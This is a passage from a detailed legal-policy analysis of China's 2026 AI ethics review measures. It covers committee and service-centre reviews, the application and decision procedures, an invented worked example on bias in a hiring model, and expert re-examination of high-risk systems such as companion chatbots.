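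People who work for no organisation have a similar route. The 2023 Measures first allowed them to commission a review (周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银, 2024, *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*), and the 2026 Measures direct them to a service centre. A programmer who builds a companion chatbot alone at home has the same duty to get it reviewed as a company does, though probably few such programmers know this.

### Bodies already in place

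The service centre that CAICT was preparing in August 2026 would fit Article 11 because it would rely on an existing institute. Established institutions are also setting up committees, though not always for AI. Xinhua's *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences unveiled an academic ethics review committee in July 2026 and released trial rules on the use of AI in research at the same event. The academy was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Measures, and it unveiled the committee almost three years after them, though it may have handled ethics in other ways before. Compared with that, a software company that had no committee a few months after the 2026 Measures came out was not slow.

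### Choosing between a committee and a centre

A committee costs roughly the same whether it reviews one project a year or twenty, because the organisation still has to find and train seven people, pay the outsiders and keep the files. A centre charges only for the projects it reviews, if it charges at all. The 2026 Measures set no fees, and in its commentary MIIT promises small companies more support and lower compliance costs but doesn't say who will pay. A centre will almost certainly be cheaper for a company with one sensitive project every year or two.

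The committee has the advantage of knowing the work. Its members can talk to the engineers, and they may hear that a project has changed long before anyone files a report. The Xinmin Evening News article argues more broadly that a committee that guides, supervises and trains brings ethics into the organisation's own structure. A centre learns about a project mainly from the papers the applicant sends. But it reviews projects from many companies, and if it has already reviewed five hiring models, it will know better than a new committee where the sixth is likely to go wrong.

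Small companies may worry most about secrecy. An application describes the algorithm, the data sources and the planned product, which may be nearly everything of value that a start-up owns. If the company's own committee reviews it, most of this information stays inside the company, and the 2023 Measures forbid committee members to disclose or misuse technical secrets. A centre is an outside body, and the university or institute behind it may do its own AI research. Article 11 doesn't explicitly require centres to keep applications confidential, so a company should add that requirement to the contract and ask which experts will see its application.

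Centres are more independent of the applicant but face their own pressures. A centre that depends on fees has an incentive to keep its customers, and a city's own centre may share the city's reluctance to delay local companies. How far committees resist their employers has to be judged from the evidence on failed reviews.

For most small companies, a centre is the sensible choice, provided one is within reach and signs a proper confidentiality agreement. A company with a steady flow of sensitive projects should have its own committee, and on the better reading of Article 9 it must. It can still use a centre. Article 12 allows an organisation to send out a project that its committee isn't competent to review, so a committee that knows hiring software can send out a project on brain-computer interfaces. For smaller gaps in knowledge, Liu Junrong advises in 张's report that committees bring in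 independent advisers.

### Joint projects

When several organisations work on one project, Article 18 allows them to recognise each other's reviews. For example, a hospital and a software company that build a diagnostic system together may not need two full reviews. The company could accept the hospital committee's review, or the two could agree to have each committee review the part it understands. Under Article 21 of the 2023 Measures, the lead organisation may set up the arrangement.

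Recognition is optional, and it is only as reliable as the original review. The company shouldn't accept the hospital's approval if no one on the hospital's committee could judge the model. Liu told Zhang that mutual recognition is a way to make reviews more efficient without lowering their quality, and that it "does not mean no review" (不等于“不审查”). Article 18 applies only to partners in the same project, so a company can't rely on a competitor's approval just because their products are alike.

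Article 12 of the 2023 Measures requires an international project within their scope to pass the ethics reviews prescribed in each partner's country before work begins. A university in Chengdu that develops a medical model with one in Germany must therefore pass the Chinese review and any review required under German rules before starting.

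## The ordinary review, from application to follow-up

Articles 12 to 20 of the 2026 Measures set out the ordinary review, from the project leader's application to the checks that continue after approval. Service centres and ethics committees follow the same steps.

### The application file

Under Article 12, applicants submit a project plan, an assessment of the project's ethical risks, and a written promise to follow the rules on AI ethics and research integrity.

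The plan is the longest part. It covers the aims, staff and funding, the legal papers of the organisations involved, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the developer will test the system, and who is expected to use it. For the model that ranks job applicants, the entry on data probably matters most. The developer might explain there that the model learns from recruiters' past decisions at three client companies, and that hardly any women applied for engineering jobs at one of them. The committee would then know to ask whether the model will copy the recruiters' old habits. It would learn almost nothing from an entry that read only "historical recruitment data".

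The risk assessment describes what could go wrong and how the developer would detect and respond to it. The 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, also listed risks from "misuse, and abuse", but the final Chinese text lists only risks from the expected application. This change matters little for the hiring model but a lot for a voice-cloning tool, which might be meant for audiobooks but also attract fraudsters. A committee should still ask about fraud. It can do so because Article 12 lists only what the file "mainly" includes and the 2023 Measures let committees request other materials.

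The final text also leaves out the draft's request that applicants explain how the developer cleans its data. That is a loss, because careless cleaning can remove whole groups of people from the data. The final text adds a requirement that applicants describe how they will monitor risks and give early warning of them.

The written promise gives the committee no information about the project. Its main use comes later, if the project leader breaks it.

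Committees that reuse older forms will have to adapt them. Chongqing's 2024 guide includes an application form with boxes for the purpose, scientific basis, procedure, risks and value of the research. The form would suit a laboratory study, but it has no box for training data or how an algorithm works.

### Acceptance and the choice of procedure

Under Article 13, the committee first decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must tell the applicant about all of them at the same time.

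Chongqing's acceptance notice records the documents received and the date, and the committee's secretary signs it. The date matters because the committee has 30 days from acceptance to make a decision. The Measures set no time limit for accepting a file, so a committee could leave one unread for weeks and still meet its deadline. Provinces could close this gap in their detailed rules by giving committees, say, five working days to accept or reject a file.

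The committee also chooses the procedure, according to how likely and how serious the risks are and how urgent the project is.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Projects that don't qualify for either of the others | A meeting of at least five members | 30 days from acceptance; longer in special cases |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life; a small change to an approved plan; a follow-up with no major changes | Two or more members chosen by the chair | The same |
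| Emergency | Public emergencies and similar situations | Depends on the committee's own emergency rules | Generally 72 hours |

The hiring model belongs in the general procedure because, if it were sold to fifty employers, it would repeat the same mistake at all of them. Its developer might argue that the risk is ordinary because job applicants already meet unfair recruiters in daily life, but each of those recruiters affects only the applicants to one company.

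### The meeting

The chair or a deputy chair leads the meeting, and at least five members must attend. Article 14 requires those present to cover the kinds of expertise listed in Article 10, while the 2023 rule also requires members from outside the organisation. A company could therefore read the 2026 text as allowing a meeting of five of its own employees. But Article 10 also incorporates the general rules on committee membership, so a careful chair would make sure that an outsider attends.

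The 2026 Measures don't specify how members vote, so the 2023 rule applies. In CSET's translation, a decision needs approval from at least two-thirds of the members present. With five or six members present, four have to agree, and with seven, five. A refusal needs the same majority as an approval, so a three-to-two vote produces no decision. Neither set of Measures covers this. The obvious course is to ask the applicant for whatever the dissenters found missing and vote again.

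The committee can call in the applicant to explain the plan. It can also invite advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote. If only an adviser can interpret the test results, the members have to understand the adviser's explanation well enough to vote themselves.

### The six criteria

Article 15 directs reviewers to focus on human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Xinhua's English report named only the first three. All but transparency correspond to requirements in the 2021 ethical norms, whose sixth requirement was better ethical literacy. The 2025 draft had no separate heading for privacy.

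Most of the criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has taken measures against bias. An applicant can answer yes to all of them without giving evidence, so much of a reviewer's work is asking for it.

Medical imaging has the most detailed official guidance on what that evidence might be. *从原则倡导到精细指导* (刘垠, 2026) describes an ethics guideline for research on AI that reads scans, which the science ministry published on 27 August 2026. The guideline is separate from the pilot and covers only imaging, but a committee reviewing another kind of project could use much of it.

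Reviewers assess well-being by asking whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. They should also ask who benefits. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, said that older people and others with weak digital skills gain little from medical AI and are also less able to recognise its risks. An applicant could answer by comparing the new system with current practice and reporting separate results for the people who use it and the people it affects. "The model will make recruitment more efficient" is a poor answer because the employer gets the efficiency while job applicants bear the risk.

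Fairness covers how the developer selects training data, designs the model, and tries to prevent discrimination and the exploitation of workers by algorithms. The best evidence is test results for each group of people, with an explanation of any differences. According to *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (2026), a second report by 刘垠, the imaging guideline calls for measurable indicators of bias and a way to monitor them. Leaving sex out of the model's inputs isn't enough to show fairness, because the model can often infer it from other details, such as a gap in employment.

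To be controllable, a system has to cope with unfamiliar conditions and interference, and its users have to be able to guide and overrule it. For imaging systems, the guideline calls for tests across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients. Tests of a hiring model could use CVs from another industry, or CVs in which applicants have hidden keywords to raise their rank. To assess human control, the committee should look at what the recruiter sees on the screen. A recruiter who sees only the top thirty names and cannot bring back the others has little control, even if they make the final decision.

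Developers also need plans for monitoring the system and handling emergencies, and MIIT adds in its commentary that these plans should be workable. A workable plan names the person who can switch the system off outside working hours, rather than just promising that "the team will respond promptly".

On transparency, the committee asks whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, how it works, how people interact with it, and its risks, and whether the developer uses technical means to make the system easier to explain. The applicant should supply the actual notice that people will read and some sample explanations, so that reviewers can check them. For example, if a job applicant is told that a missing certificate lowered their rank, adding the certificate should raise it. A forty-page technical description would be inadequate for job applicants, even if it were accurate.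 The word "reasonably" (合理) leaves room for trade secrets, but they don't justify refusing to explain anything at all.

Accountability depends mostly on records. Logs must contain enough information about the data, algorithm, model and system to trace what happened at each stage. A good test is to choose one rejected applicant and ask the developer to show which version of the model ranked that person, what data it used, and who approved that version. Logs would fail this test if they recorded only crashes or if the company deleted them after a month. Article 15 also includes the qualifications of the project's staff under accountability.

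Privacy covers the collection, storage, processing and use of personal data. An applicant could list every item of data, the reason for collecting it, who can see it, and when the company will delete it. Under the imaging guideline, once data has been de-identified, nobody should be able to identify the person again or restore the original information. Removing only the names from CVs falls well short of that standard, because an employer, a job title and a graduation year are often enough to identify someone.

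Privacy and fairness can also conflict. A company can't compare results for men and women unless it knows each applicant's sex. The committee could let the company keep that information in a separate file, for testing only.

### Three possible decisions

Within 30 calendar days of accepting an application, the committee approves the project, requires changes and a second review, or refuses it. In complex cases it can extend the deadline, but it must give a new date. If it does not approve the project, it must suggest changes or give reasons.

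English translations differ on the middle decision. Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification", but the Chinese in Article 16 is 修改后再审, "review again after modification". MIIT's commentary uses the same words, and CSET's translation of the 2025 draft has "review again after revision", so the draft already required another review. The 2023 Measures give committees both options, approval with modifications (修改后批准) and another review after modifications, so the drafters of the 2026 Measures knew of the first option and left it out.

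The difference affects when a developer can start work. Under the Chinese text, a company that receives this decision doesn't have approval yet, whereas approval after modification would let it make the changes and begin. The company must return with a revised plan, and the committee may find that the changes don't work or have caused a new problem. The Measures don't specify whether a second 30-day period then begins, but a company would be wise to allow for one.

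The list of decisions doesn't include approval subject to small corrections, which could be a nuisance when the only fault is a badly worded notice. A committee might claim that it can still approve a project this way because the list ends with 等, which can mean "and so on". It would be safer to have small faults corrected before the vote, and Article 16 allows the committee to extend its deadline while the applicant corrects the documents.

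Chongqing's guide correctly lists all four decisions under the 2023 Measures, but its ballot paper offers only three: agree, agree after necessary changes, and disagree. A committee that copied this old ballot for an AI project would give its members an option that Article 16 doesn't list and omit one that it does.

### A worked example: the hiring model

The facts and numbers in this example are invented. A company built a prototype of its hiring model in a small preliminary study that its committee had approved, and now wants to develop it into a product. It has tested the prototype on the applications of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and counted how many the model advanced to an interview.

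| Version | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Revised prototype | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 252 of 1,000 (25.2%) | 0.90 |

At the first meeting, the committee sees only the first version. An invited statistician explains that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points between groups of this size. The gap here is nine, so something in the data or the model is causing it.

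The committee asks whether the men in the test were better qualified. The company replies that education and years of experience were similar, but more of the women had employment gaps, and the model ranked applicants with gaps lower. The recruiter on the committee asks whether people with such gaps do the job any worse. The company doesn't know. It had trained the model on past hiring decisions, in which recruiters had often rejected these applicants.

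The committee decides to review the project again after the company makes changes. It asks the company to stop the model from penalising employment gaps, repeat the test on new applications, and have recruiters read a sample of the CVs without seeing the model's ranking.

At the second meeting the ratio is 0.90. The committee first asks whether the company tested the model on new applications, and it had. This matters because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it does well on one set of applications learns little about how it will do on the next. The committee then asks whether the company simply lowered the pass mark for women, which would be another kind of unequal treatment. The company had not, and the recruiters found the women whom the model advanced as suitable as the men.

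The remaining gap of 2.8 percentage points could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove the model is fair. For example, the test included only 60 women over 50, too few to show whether the model treats them worse than younger women. The committee approves the project but asks for a follow-up after six months, with results by sex and age from a larger group.

The Measures set no numerical threshold for fairness, so they did not make 0.90 a pass or 0.70 a fail. American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination in hiring. A Chinese committee can use that figure or choose another. It could approve a model with a ratio of 0.70 if the employer showed that the gap came from a genuine requirement of the job, such as a licence that fewer women in the test held.

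This flexibility is reasonable, since a gap that is tolerable in film recommendations may not be in hiring. But two committees can also reach opposite decisions on the same results. Until a standard on risk assessment sets a figure, a committee would be wise to decide what gap it will accept before it sees the results, because otherwise it may settle for whatever gap the company has achieved.

### Appeals

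An applicant has three working days after receiving a decision to appeal it. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for either step, so the 2026 rules give applicants a faster answer but much less time to prepare. A company that receives a refusal on a Friday has until about the following Wednesday to write its appeal and attach the supporting documents required by the general rules.

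Applicants appeal to the committee that made the decision. This works well enough for a factual mistake, such as a misread table, but it is less useful if the applicant thinks the committee judged the risk too harshly, because the same people will judge it again. A company told to change its plan will often find it quicker to make the changes than to appeal.

Only the applicant can appeal under Article 16, so the people the hiring model will rank can't use that appeal to challenge its approval. Most of them will never know that a committee discussed the model.

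### Follow-up reviews

After approval, the project leader has to watch for changes in the ethical risks and report them. The committee carries out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months. It checks whether the team is following the approved plan, whether the safeguards are in place, and whether the risks have changed. If necessary, it can suspend or end the project.

The 2023 Measures also require a report when changes to the plan or to outside conditions may have changed the risks. If the makers of the hiring model decided to sell it to universities for choosing students, they would have to report the change without waiting for the next annual review. The committee would assess the new use, decide whether work could continue, and hold a new review if necessary.

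Arguing for such checks on practical grounds, Liu Junrong told Zhang that ethics can't depend on the review alone, because the researchers have to carry out what the committee approved. A follow-up should therefore look at how the project actually runs. If the project leader only ticks "no change" on a form, the committee has just the leader's word, which may be mistaken or misleading.

The Measures don't specify whether follow-up checks stop when the product goes on sale. Under the imaging guideline, reviewers should keep checking for "performance drift" after a model goes into use. Drift happens when conditions no longer match the data the model learned from, for example after a hospital buys new scanners. Hiring conditions also change, so a committee could ask for results from the first year of use as a condition of its approval.

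Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. Both involve repeated checks, but the body that can suspend an AI project is often a committee inside the company that wants to sell it, whereas a public authority decides whether a drug stays on the market.

### The simplified procedure

Many follow-ups don't need a full meeting. Under Articles 19 and 20, two members can handle a follow-up if the project hasn't changed much. They can also review projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, such as a tool that suggests titles for a company's internal reports.

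Small changes to an approved plan also qualify, as long as they don't increase the risk relative to the benefit. The 2023 Measures require that a change not "affect" this balance, so read strictly, they required a full meeting even for a change that made a project safer. The new wording lets a developer add a safeguard without waiting for a full meeting.

Under the simplified procedure, two members can approve a project but can't refuse it. If they reach a negative opinion, have doubts about the content or disagree, the case goes to the general procedure. The 2023 Measures add that either member can ask for a full meeting, and that the decision must explain why the committee used the simplified procedure. The public has less protection than applicants, because two members who both overlook a problem can approve the project without anyone else seeing it. The chair chooses the two members and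 should include someone who knows the technology.

A company told to change its plan usually can't use this procedure for the second review. Article 19 covers small changes to plans that a committee has already approved, and this plan hasn't been approved yet.

### Emergency reviews

Article 27 requires every committee to have written rules for emergencies. An emergency review should generally take no more than 72 hours. For a project on the re-examination list, the committee should generally finish the first review within 36 hours.

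The 2026 Measures set no separate time limit for the outside experts who then re-examine the project. The 2023 Measures count the experts' work as part of the 72 hours, so if that rule still applies, they have whatever time remains. Suppose that during an epidemic a hospital wants to develop a system that decides, with little human involvement, which patients go to intensive care. If the period starts at eight on Monday morning, the committee has until eight on Tuesday evening. Under the 2023 rule, the experts have until eight on Thursday morning.

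A committee has to prepare in advance to find five members and an intensive care specialist in that time. It needs a list of people it can reach at night and an application form short enough for a busy hospital to complete. Under Article 28, the committee may invite expert advisers when necessary. The 2023 Measures are stricter and require it to invite an expert if no member knows the field.

Expedited review requires a public emergency or something comparable, so a launch date or a competitor's new product doesn't qualify. The 2023 Measures also forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards. A committee with three days will still check less than one with thirty, which is why Article 28 calls for closer follow-up. For the intensive-care system, the first follow-up should come within days of its first use on patients, since a mistake could kill patients long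 before the usual check.

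## The second review by outside experts for high-risk projects

Most AI projects can begin once a committee approves them. For three kinds of project that the government considers especially risky, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The developer must then apply to the authorities for expert re-examination (专家复核), in which outside experts check the committee's work, and wait for the outcome before starting. 周维佳 and colleagues point out that the 2023 Measures introduced this second review for all fields of science. The 2026 Measures keep it for AI with a few changes.

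### The three categories

The re-examination list is a short annex to the 2026 Measures. One entry covers the development of "human-computer fusion" (人机融合) systems, as CSET translates the term, that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A headset that reads brain signals and is designed to lift a patient's mood obviously fits this description, but it is much less clear that a chatbot does.

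The public-opinion entry covers models, apps and systems able to "mobilize public opinion or channel social consciousness". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王, 洪 et al., 2026), by lawyers at Han Kun, suggests AI opinion leaders and virtual presenters with large audiences as examples. A news app's recommendation algorithm probably fits too, since it determines what millions of people read first. The Chinese text joins the two abilities with 和, which normally means "and", though CSET's translation uses "or". On a strict reading, a system needs both abilities, so the entry leaves out an events app that can bring a crowd together but doesn't influence what people think.

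The autonomy entry covers automated decision systems with "a high degree of autonomy" where safety or health is at risk, such as a driverless taxi or a system that allocates intensive-care beds. Neither set of Measures defines "a high degree". A developer could add a person who presses "confirm" and argue that the system no longer qualifies. A committee can test that argument by asking how long the person has for each decision and how often they change one, because someone who works too fast, such as a doctor who approves 200 scans an hour, exercises little judgment.

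A product can fall under more than one entry. 段 and colleagues mention a care robot with a lifelike face, which keeps an old person company and also moves around the home.

### Who decides what is on the list

MIIT and the science ministry draw up the list with other departments and can change it at any time. Under the 2023 Measures, the science ministry published the list alone. That earlier list has seven entries in CSET's translation. Four concern biology and brain implants, and the other three match the 2026 AI list almost word for word. AI projects of these three kinds have therefore needed re-examination since the 2023 Measures took effect on 1 December 2023.

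Provinces in the pilot can't add or remove entries on the national list, but they can propose changes based on their cases and explain entries in their own detailed rules. For a company unsure whether its product is covered, examples in those rules may be more useful than a new national entry.

The organisation's own committee decides whether each project is on the list. If it decides that a project isn't, the outside experts never review it. A company in a hurry has a reason to read the list narrowly, and the entries are vague enough to allow that.

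### From the first review to the follow-up

Once the committee or service centre has approved a listed project, the organisation applies for re-examination. Most organisations apply to the provincial department in charge. Centrally owned companies, and the universities, institutes and hospitals that belong directly to central bodies, apply to the ministry that oversees them. For example, a start-up in Hangzhou would apply to the provincial department in Zhejiang, while a laboratory at Zhejiang University would apply to the Ministry of Education, which runs the university. In a joint project, the lead organisation applies for all the partners.

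The pilot requires each province to carry out at least three re-examinations. Because of this split, projects from central bodies in a province's territory presumably don't count toward that number.

The province or ministry then appoints a group of at least five experts, who between them know the technology, ethics and law. It can hand the work to a service centre. Neither centres nor committee members may review the same project twice, and the experts must declare their interests. Finding independent experts may be the hardest step in a young field, because many of the people who understand companion chatbots work for companies that sell them.

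The 2026 Measures require that the applicant receive the experts' opinion within 30 days of applying, dropping the word "generally" that qualified this deadline in the 2023 Measures. The committee then makes the final decision "according to" (根据) the opinion.

Neither set of Measures states whether the committee may depart from the experts' recommendation. Approving a project that the experts had rejected would be very hard to defend, since the 2023 Measures make it a violation to start a listed project that hasn't passed re-examination. The committee could probably still refuse a project that the experts had approved, for instance if the company had since lost its safety engineer. A company that disagrees with the experts has no obvious way to challenge them, because it can appeal to its committee, but the committee has to follow the same opinion.

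Listed projects generally have a follow-up review at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for other projects. If the ethical risks change significantly, the developer has to repeat both the first review and the re-examination.

### What the experts check

Article 29 of the 2023 Measures directs the experts to examine the committee's opinion rather than repeat its review. They check whether the opinion complies with Chinese law, national rules and ethical requirements, and whether it is reasonable, meaning that the committee assessed the risks and safeguards fully and appropriately. They may also look at anything else they think necessary, so they can examine the project itself if the committee's reasoning worries them.

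When judging reasonableness, the experts must consider the needs of technological development and "the actual situation of China's S&T development". An expert could cite this phrase to accept a risk because the country lacks the technology, or to reject a safeguard that only the largest companies can afford. The article gives no guidance on how to weigh these considerations against harm to users.

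The experts work from the original application file, the committee's opinion and any other papers they request, and they can call in the committee and the developers to explain. They don't have to meet in person or test a prototype, so they share the committee's weakness of depending on what the applicant wrote. But a committee that knows outsiders may read its opinion has a reason to record why it approved a project. If the committee writes only that "the risks are acceptable", five experts can't judge whether its opinion is reasonable, and they would have good grounds to reject it.

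The group needs the votes of at least two-thirds of all its experts to approve or disapprove a project. A committee counts only the members present, so an absence matters more in the expert group. In a group of five, four must agree, so if one is absent, the other four must be unanimous. Unlike the committee, the experts can't ask for changes and then review the project again. An expert who likes a project but wants another safeguard has to vote yes without it or vote no. In practice, the group would probably ask the company informally to amend the plan before the vote.

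### Does a companion chatbot count?

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to develop a chatbot for lonely adults. The chatbot will remember past conversations, speak in a warm voice, and message users who have been quiet for a day.

The word "fusion" counts against reading this entry to include chatbots, because 融合 means merging, and a person talking to a chatbot doesn't merge with it. On the 2023 list, the entry comes directly after clinical research on brain implants, which suggests that the drafters meant devices that work together with a body, such as powered limbs or brain-signal headsets. The drafters also had a term for ordinary software, "algorithmic models, applications, and systems", which they used in the public-opinion entry but not here.

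The rest of the entry supports including companion chatbots. It defines the danger by effects on behaviour and emotions, and affecting emotions is the purpose of a companion chatbot much more than of a powered limb. 段 and colleagues think that human-like AI very probably (很可能) falls on the list, although their example for this entry is a companion with a physical body. Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes expert review as applying to high-risk activities "affecting human behavior, emotions, or health" and doesn't mention fusion. Xinhua also gave emotional dependence as one of the two risks that prompted the pilot. If companion chatbots were off the list, the pilot's strictest procedure would miss many of the products that cause such dependence.

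Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, the broad one better reflects what officials want. A careful company would apply for re-examination, because that takes about a month, while wrongly assuming that the list excludes its project would put the whole project in breach of the rules. The two ministries could remove the ambiguity by adding "including companion services" to the entry.

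If the chatbot grew to tens of millions of users, the committee would also have to consider the entry on public opinion, because a companion that people trust and talk to every evening could influence their views on much more than their own lives.

### The chatbot's timetable

Suppose the committee accepts the application on 1 June 2026, the first day of the pilot, and everyone uses the full time allowed.

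| Step | Date | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the application | 1 June 2026 | None |
| Committee makes its first decision | 1 July | 30 days from acceptance |
| Company applies for re-examination | 1 July, if it applies at once | None |
| Company receives the experts' opinion | 31 July | 30 days from receipt of the application |
| Committee makes its final decision | 31 July, if it decides at once | None |
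| Committee carries out the first follow-up | About the end of January 2027 | Generally six months |

The six-month follow-up falls two months after the pilot ends. Even if a project completed both reviews on this schedule, MIIT would gain no experience of the follow-up during the pilot unless the committee chose to do it early.

If the committee demanded changes and took another 30 days to review the revised plan, the experts' opinion would come on 30 August at the earliest, and later if the company needed time to make the changes. Late in the pilot, an application accepted after 1 October might not get through both reviews by 30 November.

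### What the experts might ask about the chatbot

New rules for such products took effect between the committee's first decision and the experts' deadline. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported on 10 April that the internet regulator and four other departments had issued the rules, which would apply from 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. The company's committee had almost three months' notice before it gave its opinion on 1 July, so the experts could fairly expect that opinion to take the rules into account.

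Suppose the committee approved the chatbot because it would remind users of the time every two hours and let them leave whenever they asked. Both are duties under the new rules, according to the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, so the committee's opinion would probably pass on compliance with them. It is harder to judge whether the opinion was reasonable, because the committee may have checked only that the reminders would exist, not whether they would do any good.

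董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, explain why a reminder may not be enough. Companies make money when users keep talking, and a chatbot that agrees with people keeps them talking longer. They cite experiments published in *Science* in 2026 that suggest agreeable answers can change how people see a conflict and make them less willing to repair a relationship. Nobody has built the Hangzhou chatbot yet, so the experts have no user outcomes to review. They can still ask whether the committee made the company plan a trial that measures how often users see their friends, and whether anyone at the company has the power to make the chatbot less agreeable if the results are bad.

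The same article finds a gap in the rules, which give special protection to children and older people but have no special category for adults with mental illness. 董 and 汪 propose that users complete a risk questionnaire before they can turn on the most absorbing functions, with repeat tests later and a human check if they dispute the result. They add that companies must not use the answers for advertising profiles or prices. A committee that considered only age would overlook many of the lonely adults the chatbot is meant for, and the experts could reject its opinion for that reason.

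董 and 汪 cite Chinese media reports from June 2025 that an AI chat app had led a ten-year-old girl to harm herself. The new rules forbid providers from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors, so the committee should also have asked how the company would keep children from using a product meant for adults.

### When filing can replace the experts

Article 26 exempts projects from re-examination where the state already requires registration, filing or approval, in areas such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and where ethical compliance is a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. The equivalent exemption in the 2023 Measures mentions only administrative approval. By adding registration and filing, the 2026 Measures make it easier for AI developers to qualify for an exemption than for researchers in other fields.

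Translations differ on whether a filing must meet one ethics requirement or two to qualify. Geopolitechs translates the clause as "a condition for approval or regulatory content", while CSET's translation of the identical clause in the 2025 draft uses "and". The Chinese text separates the two terms only with a comma used for lists. If both are required, a filing can hardly qualify, because it formally registers a service rather than approving it. If either is enough, a single sentence about ethics in the filing rules might suffice.

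The argument for the exemption is that it avoids duplicate work. The Hangzhou company would have to file its algorithm and send the provincial internet regulator two safety assessments, one before launch and another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The regulator shares these assessments with other departments. Five experts reviewing much the same papers again might find little new, and China has too few people with this expertise for provinces to waste their time.

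The case against counting filing as a substitute for expert review is that the country's most prominent apps would escape a review meant for high-risk systems. The public-opinion entry on the re-examination list uses nearly the same words as the filing test that 解 and colleagues describe for recommendation and deep-synthesis services. If filing counted, almost every system in that category could skip expert review once it was open to the public. The experts would be left with research systems that few people ever use, and with devices and machines outside the filing rules.

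A filing also differs from the second review because the filing rules don't require a group of outside experts that includes an ethicist and a lawyer, or require anyone to judge whether a committee reasoned well.

A further difficulty is that the committee usually has no filing to rely on when it finishes its first review, because ethics review comes before development and filing comes around launch. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider files within ten working days of starting its service. The 2023 rules on generative AI don't apply to developers who haven't offered their service to the public, and Latham & Watkins reads the rules on human-like AI the same way.

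Article 26 might mean that a company can skip the expert review because it will file later. Or it might apply only to further work on a service already filed, such as a new version of an existing app. The second reading is safer, since the first would let a company develop a risky system for years before any outsider reviewed it.

An exempt project still needs follow-up every six months rather than the ordinary twelve, because Article 25 sets the shorter interval for every project on the list, whether or not the experts examined it.

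### Which filing rules include ethics

Four sets of rules matter most for consumer AI, and all four mention ethics in some form.

| Rules | What they require on ethics | What the filing or assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022) | A management system for ethics review | Filing of the algorithm, with the provider's self-assessment |
| Deep synthesis (January 2023) | A management system for ethics review | Filing under the recommendation rules |
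| Generative AI (August 2023) | Respect for social morality and ethics; measures against discrimination | Safety assessment and filing for services that can shape public opinion |
| Human-like interactive AI (July 2026) | A management system for ethics review; no inducing emotional dependence | Safety assessment, plus filing under the recommendation rules |

None of the four sets of rules makes approval by an ethics committee a condition of filing. A management system for ethics review is a standing arrangement inside the company, so having one doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a particular project. The condition in Article 26 would be much easier to meet if the internet regulator required the proof of ethics review that Geopolitechs describes, but the rules don't require it.

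The generative AI rules are the weakest basis for an exemption. Zhao finds in *China's new AI rules* that they gave "only limited guidance on AI ethics". Article 4 mentions respect for ethics in a general sentence, then lists specific duties. A company could comply with most of those duties without weighing a project's benefits against its risks.

The rules on human-like AI come closest. Providers may not design a service to replace social contact or to make users dependent. Their safety assessment covers training data, how the company recognises users in extreme distress, how long people use the service, and how the company protects children and older people. That includes much of what an ethics committee would ask about the Hangzhou chatbot. But the seven named items in the assessment don't include ethics review, and none covers whether the product is worth its risks.

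段 and colleagues write that a companion product can skip re-examination if its filing process already includes ethics among the conditions for approval, but they don't claim that the process does. As the rules are now written, a company that wants to use Article 26 should get the province's agreement in writing. A province could make this unnecessary by publishing a list of the filings it accepts.

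### Protecting the public or controlling it

The public-opinion category has two very different interpretations. The first is that it protects people from manipulation. CSET's summary of the 2023 Measures reflects this interpretation when it refers to "AI models that can manipulate public opinion". A network of chatbots that spread a false rumour about a bank could lead customers to empty it within a day, and most governments would want such a system examined before it was built. The six criteria that reviewers apply also fit this interpretation, since they cover matters such as well-being, fairness and privacy and don't mention ideology.

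On the other interpretation, the category helps the Communist Party to control what people say and how they organise. The entry depends on what a system can do and doesn't mention lies or manipulation, so an app that let factory workers compare their pay and write a joint complaint could qualify even though it would mobilise people honestly and with their consent. Chinese officials also use the word that CSET translates as "channel" (引导) for steering public opinion through the media.

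The surrounding law supports this second interpretation. The experts must check that a committee's opinion complies with Chinese law, and Chinese law on AI is openly political. One purpose of the deep-synthesis rules is to promote "socialist core values", and the generative AI rules forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. An expert who wanted to reject a project on political grounds could easily find a provision to cite.

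The same article often serves both aims, protecting vulnerable users and restricting political speech. Under Article 8 of the rules on human-like AI, for example, regulators use the same powers to enforce a ban on content that encourages suicide and a ban on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that it considers hostile.

The category probably serves both purposes, but control better explains its breadth, because a rule aimed only at manipulation would have mentioned deception. Article 26 could exempt the largest platforms from re-examination, which is consistent with that aim if the government relies on the internet regulator to supervise their political content anyway. The experts' decisions would be better evidence of the category's purpose than its wording. If provinces published the reasons for those decisions, outsiders could see whether the experts rejected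 systems that deceive people or systems that help them organise.

### The EU's high-risk classes

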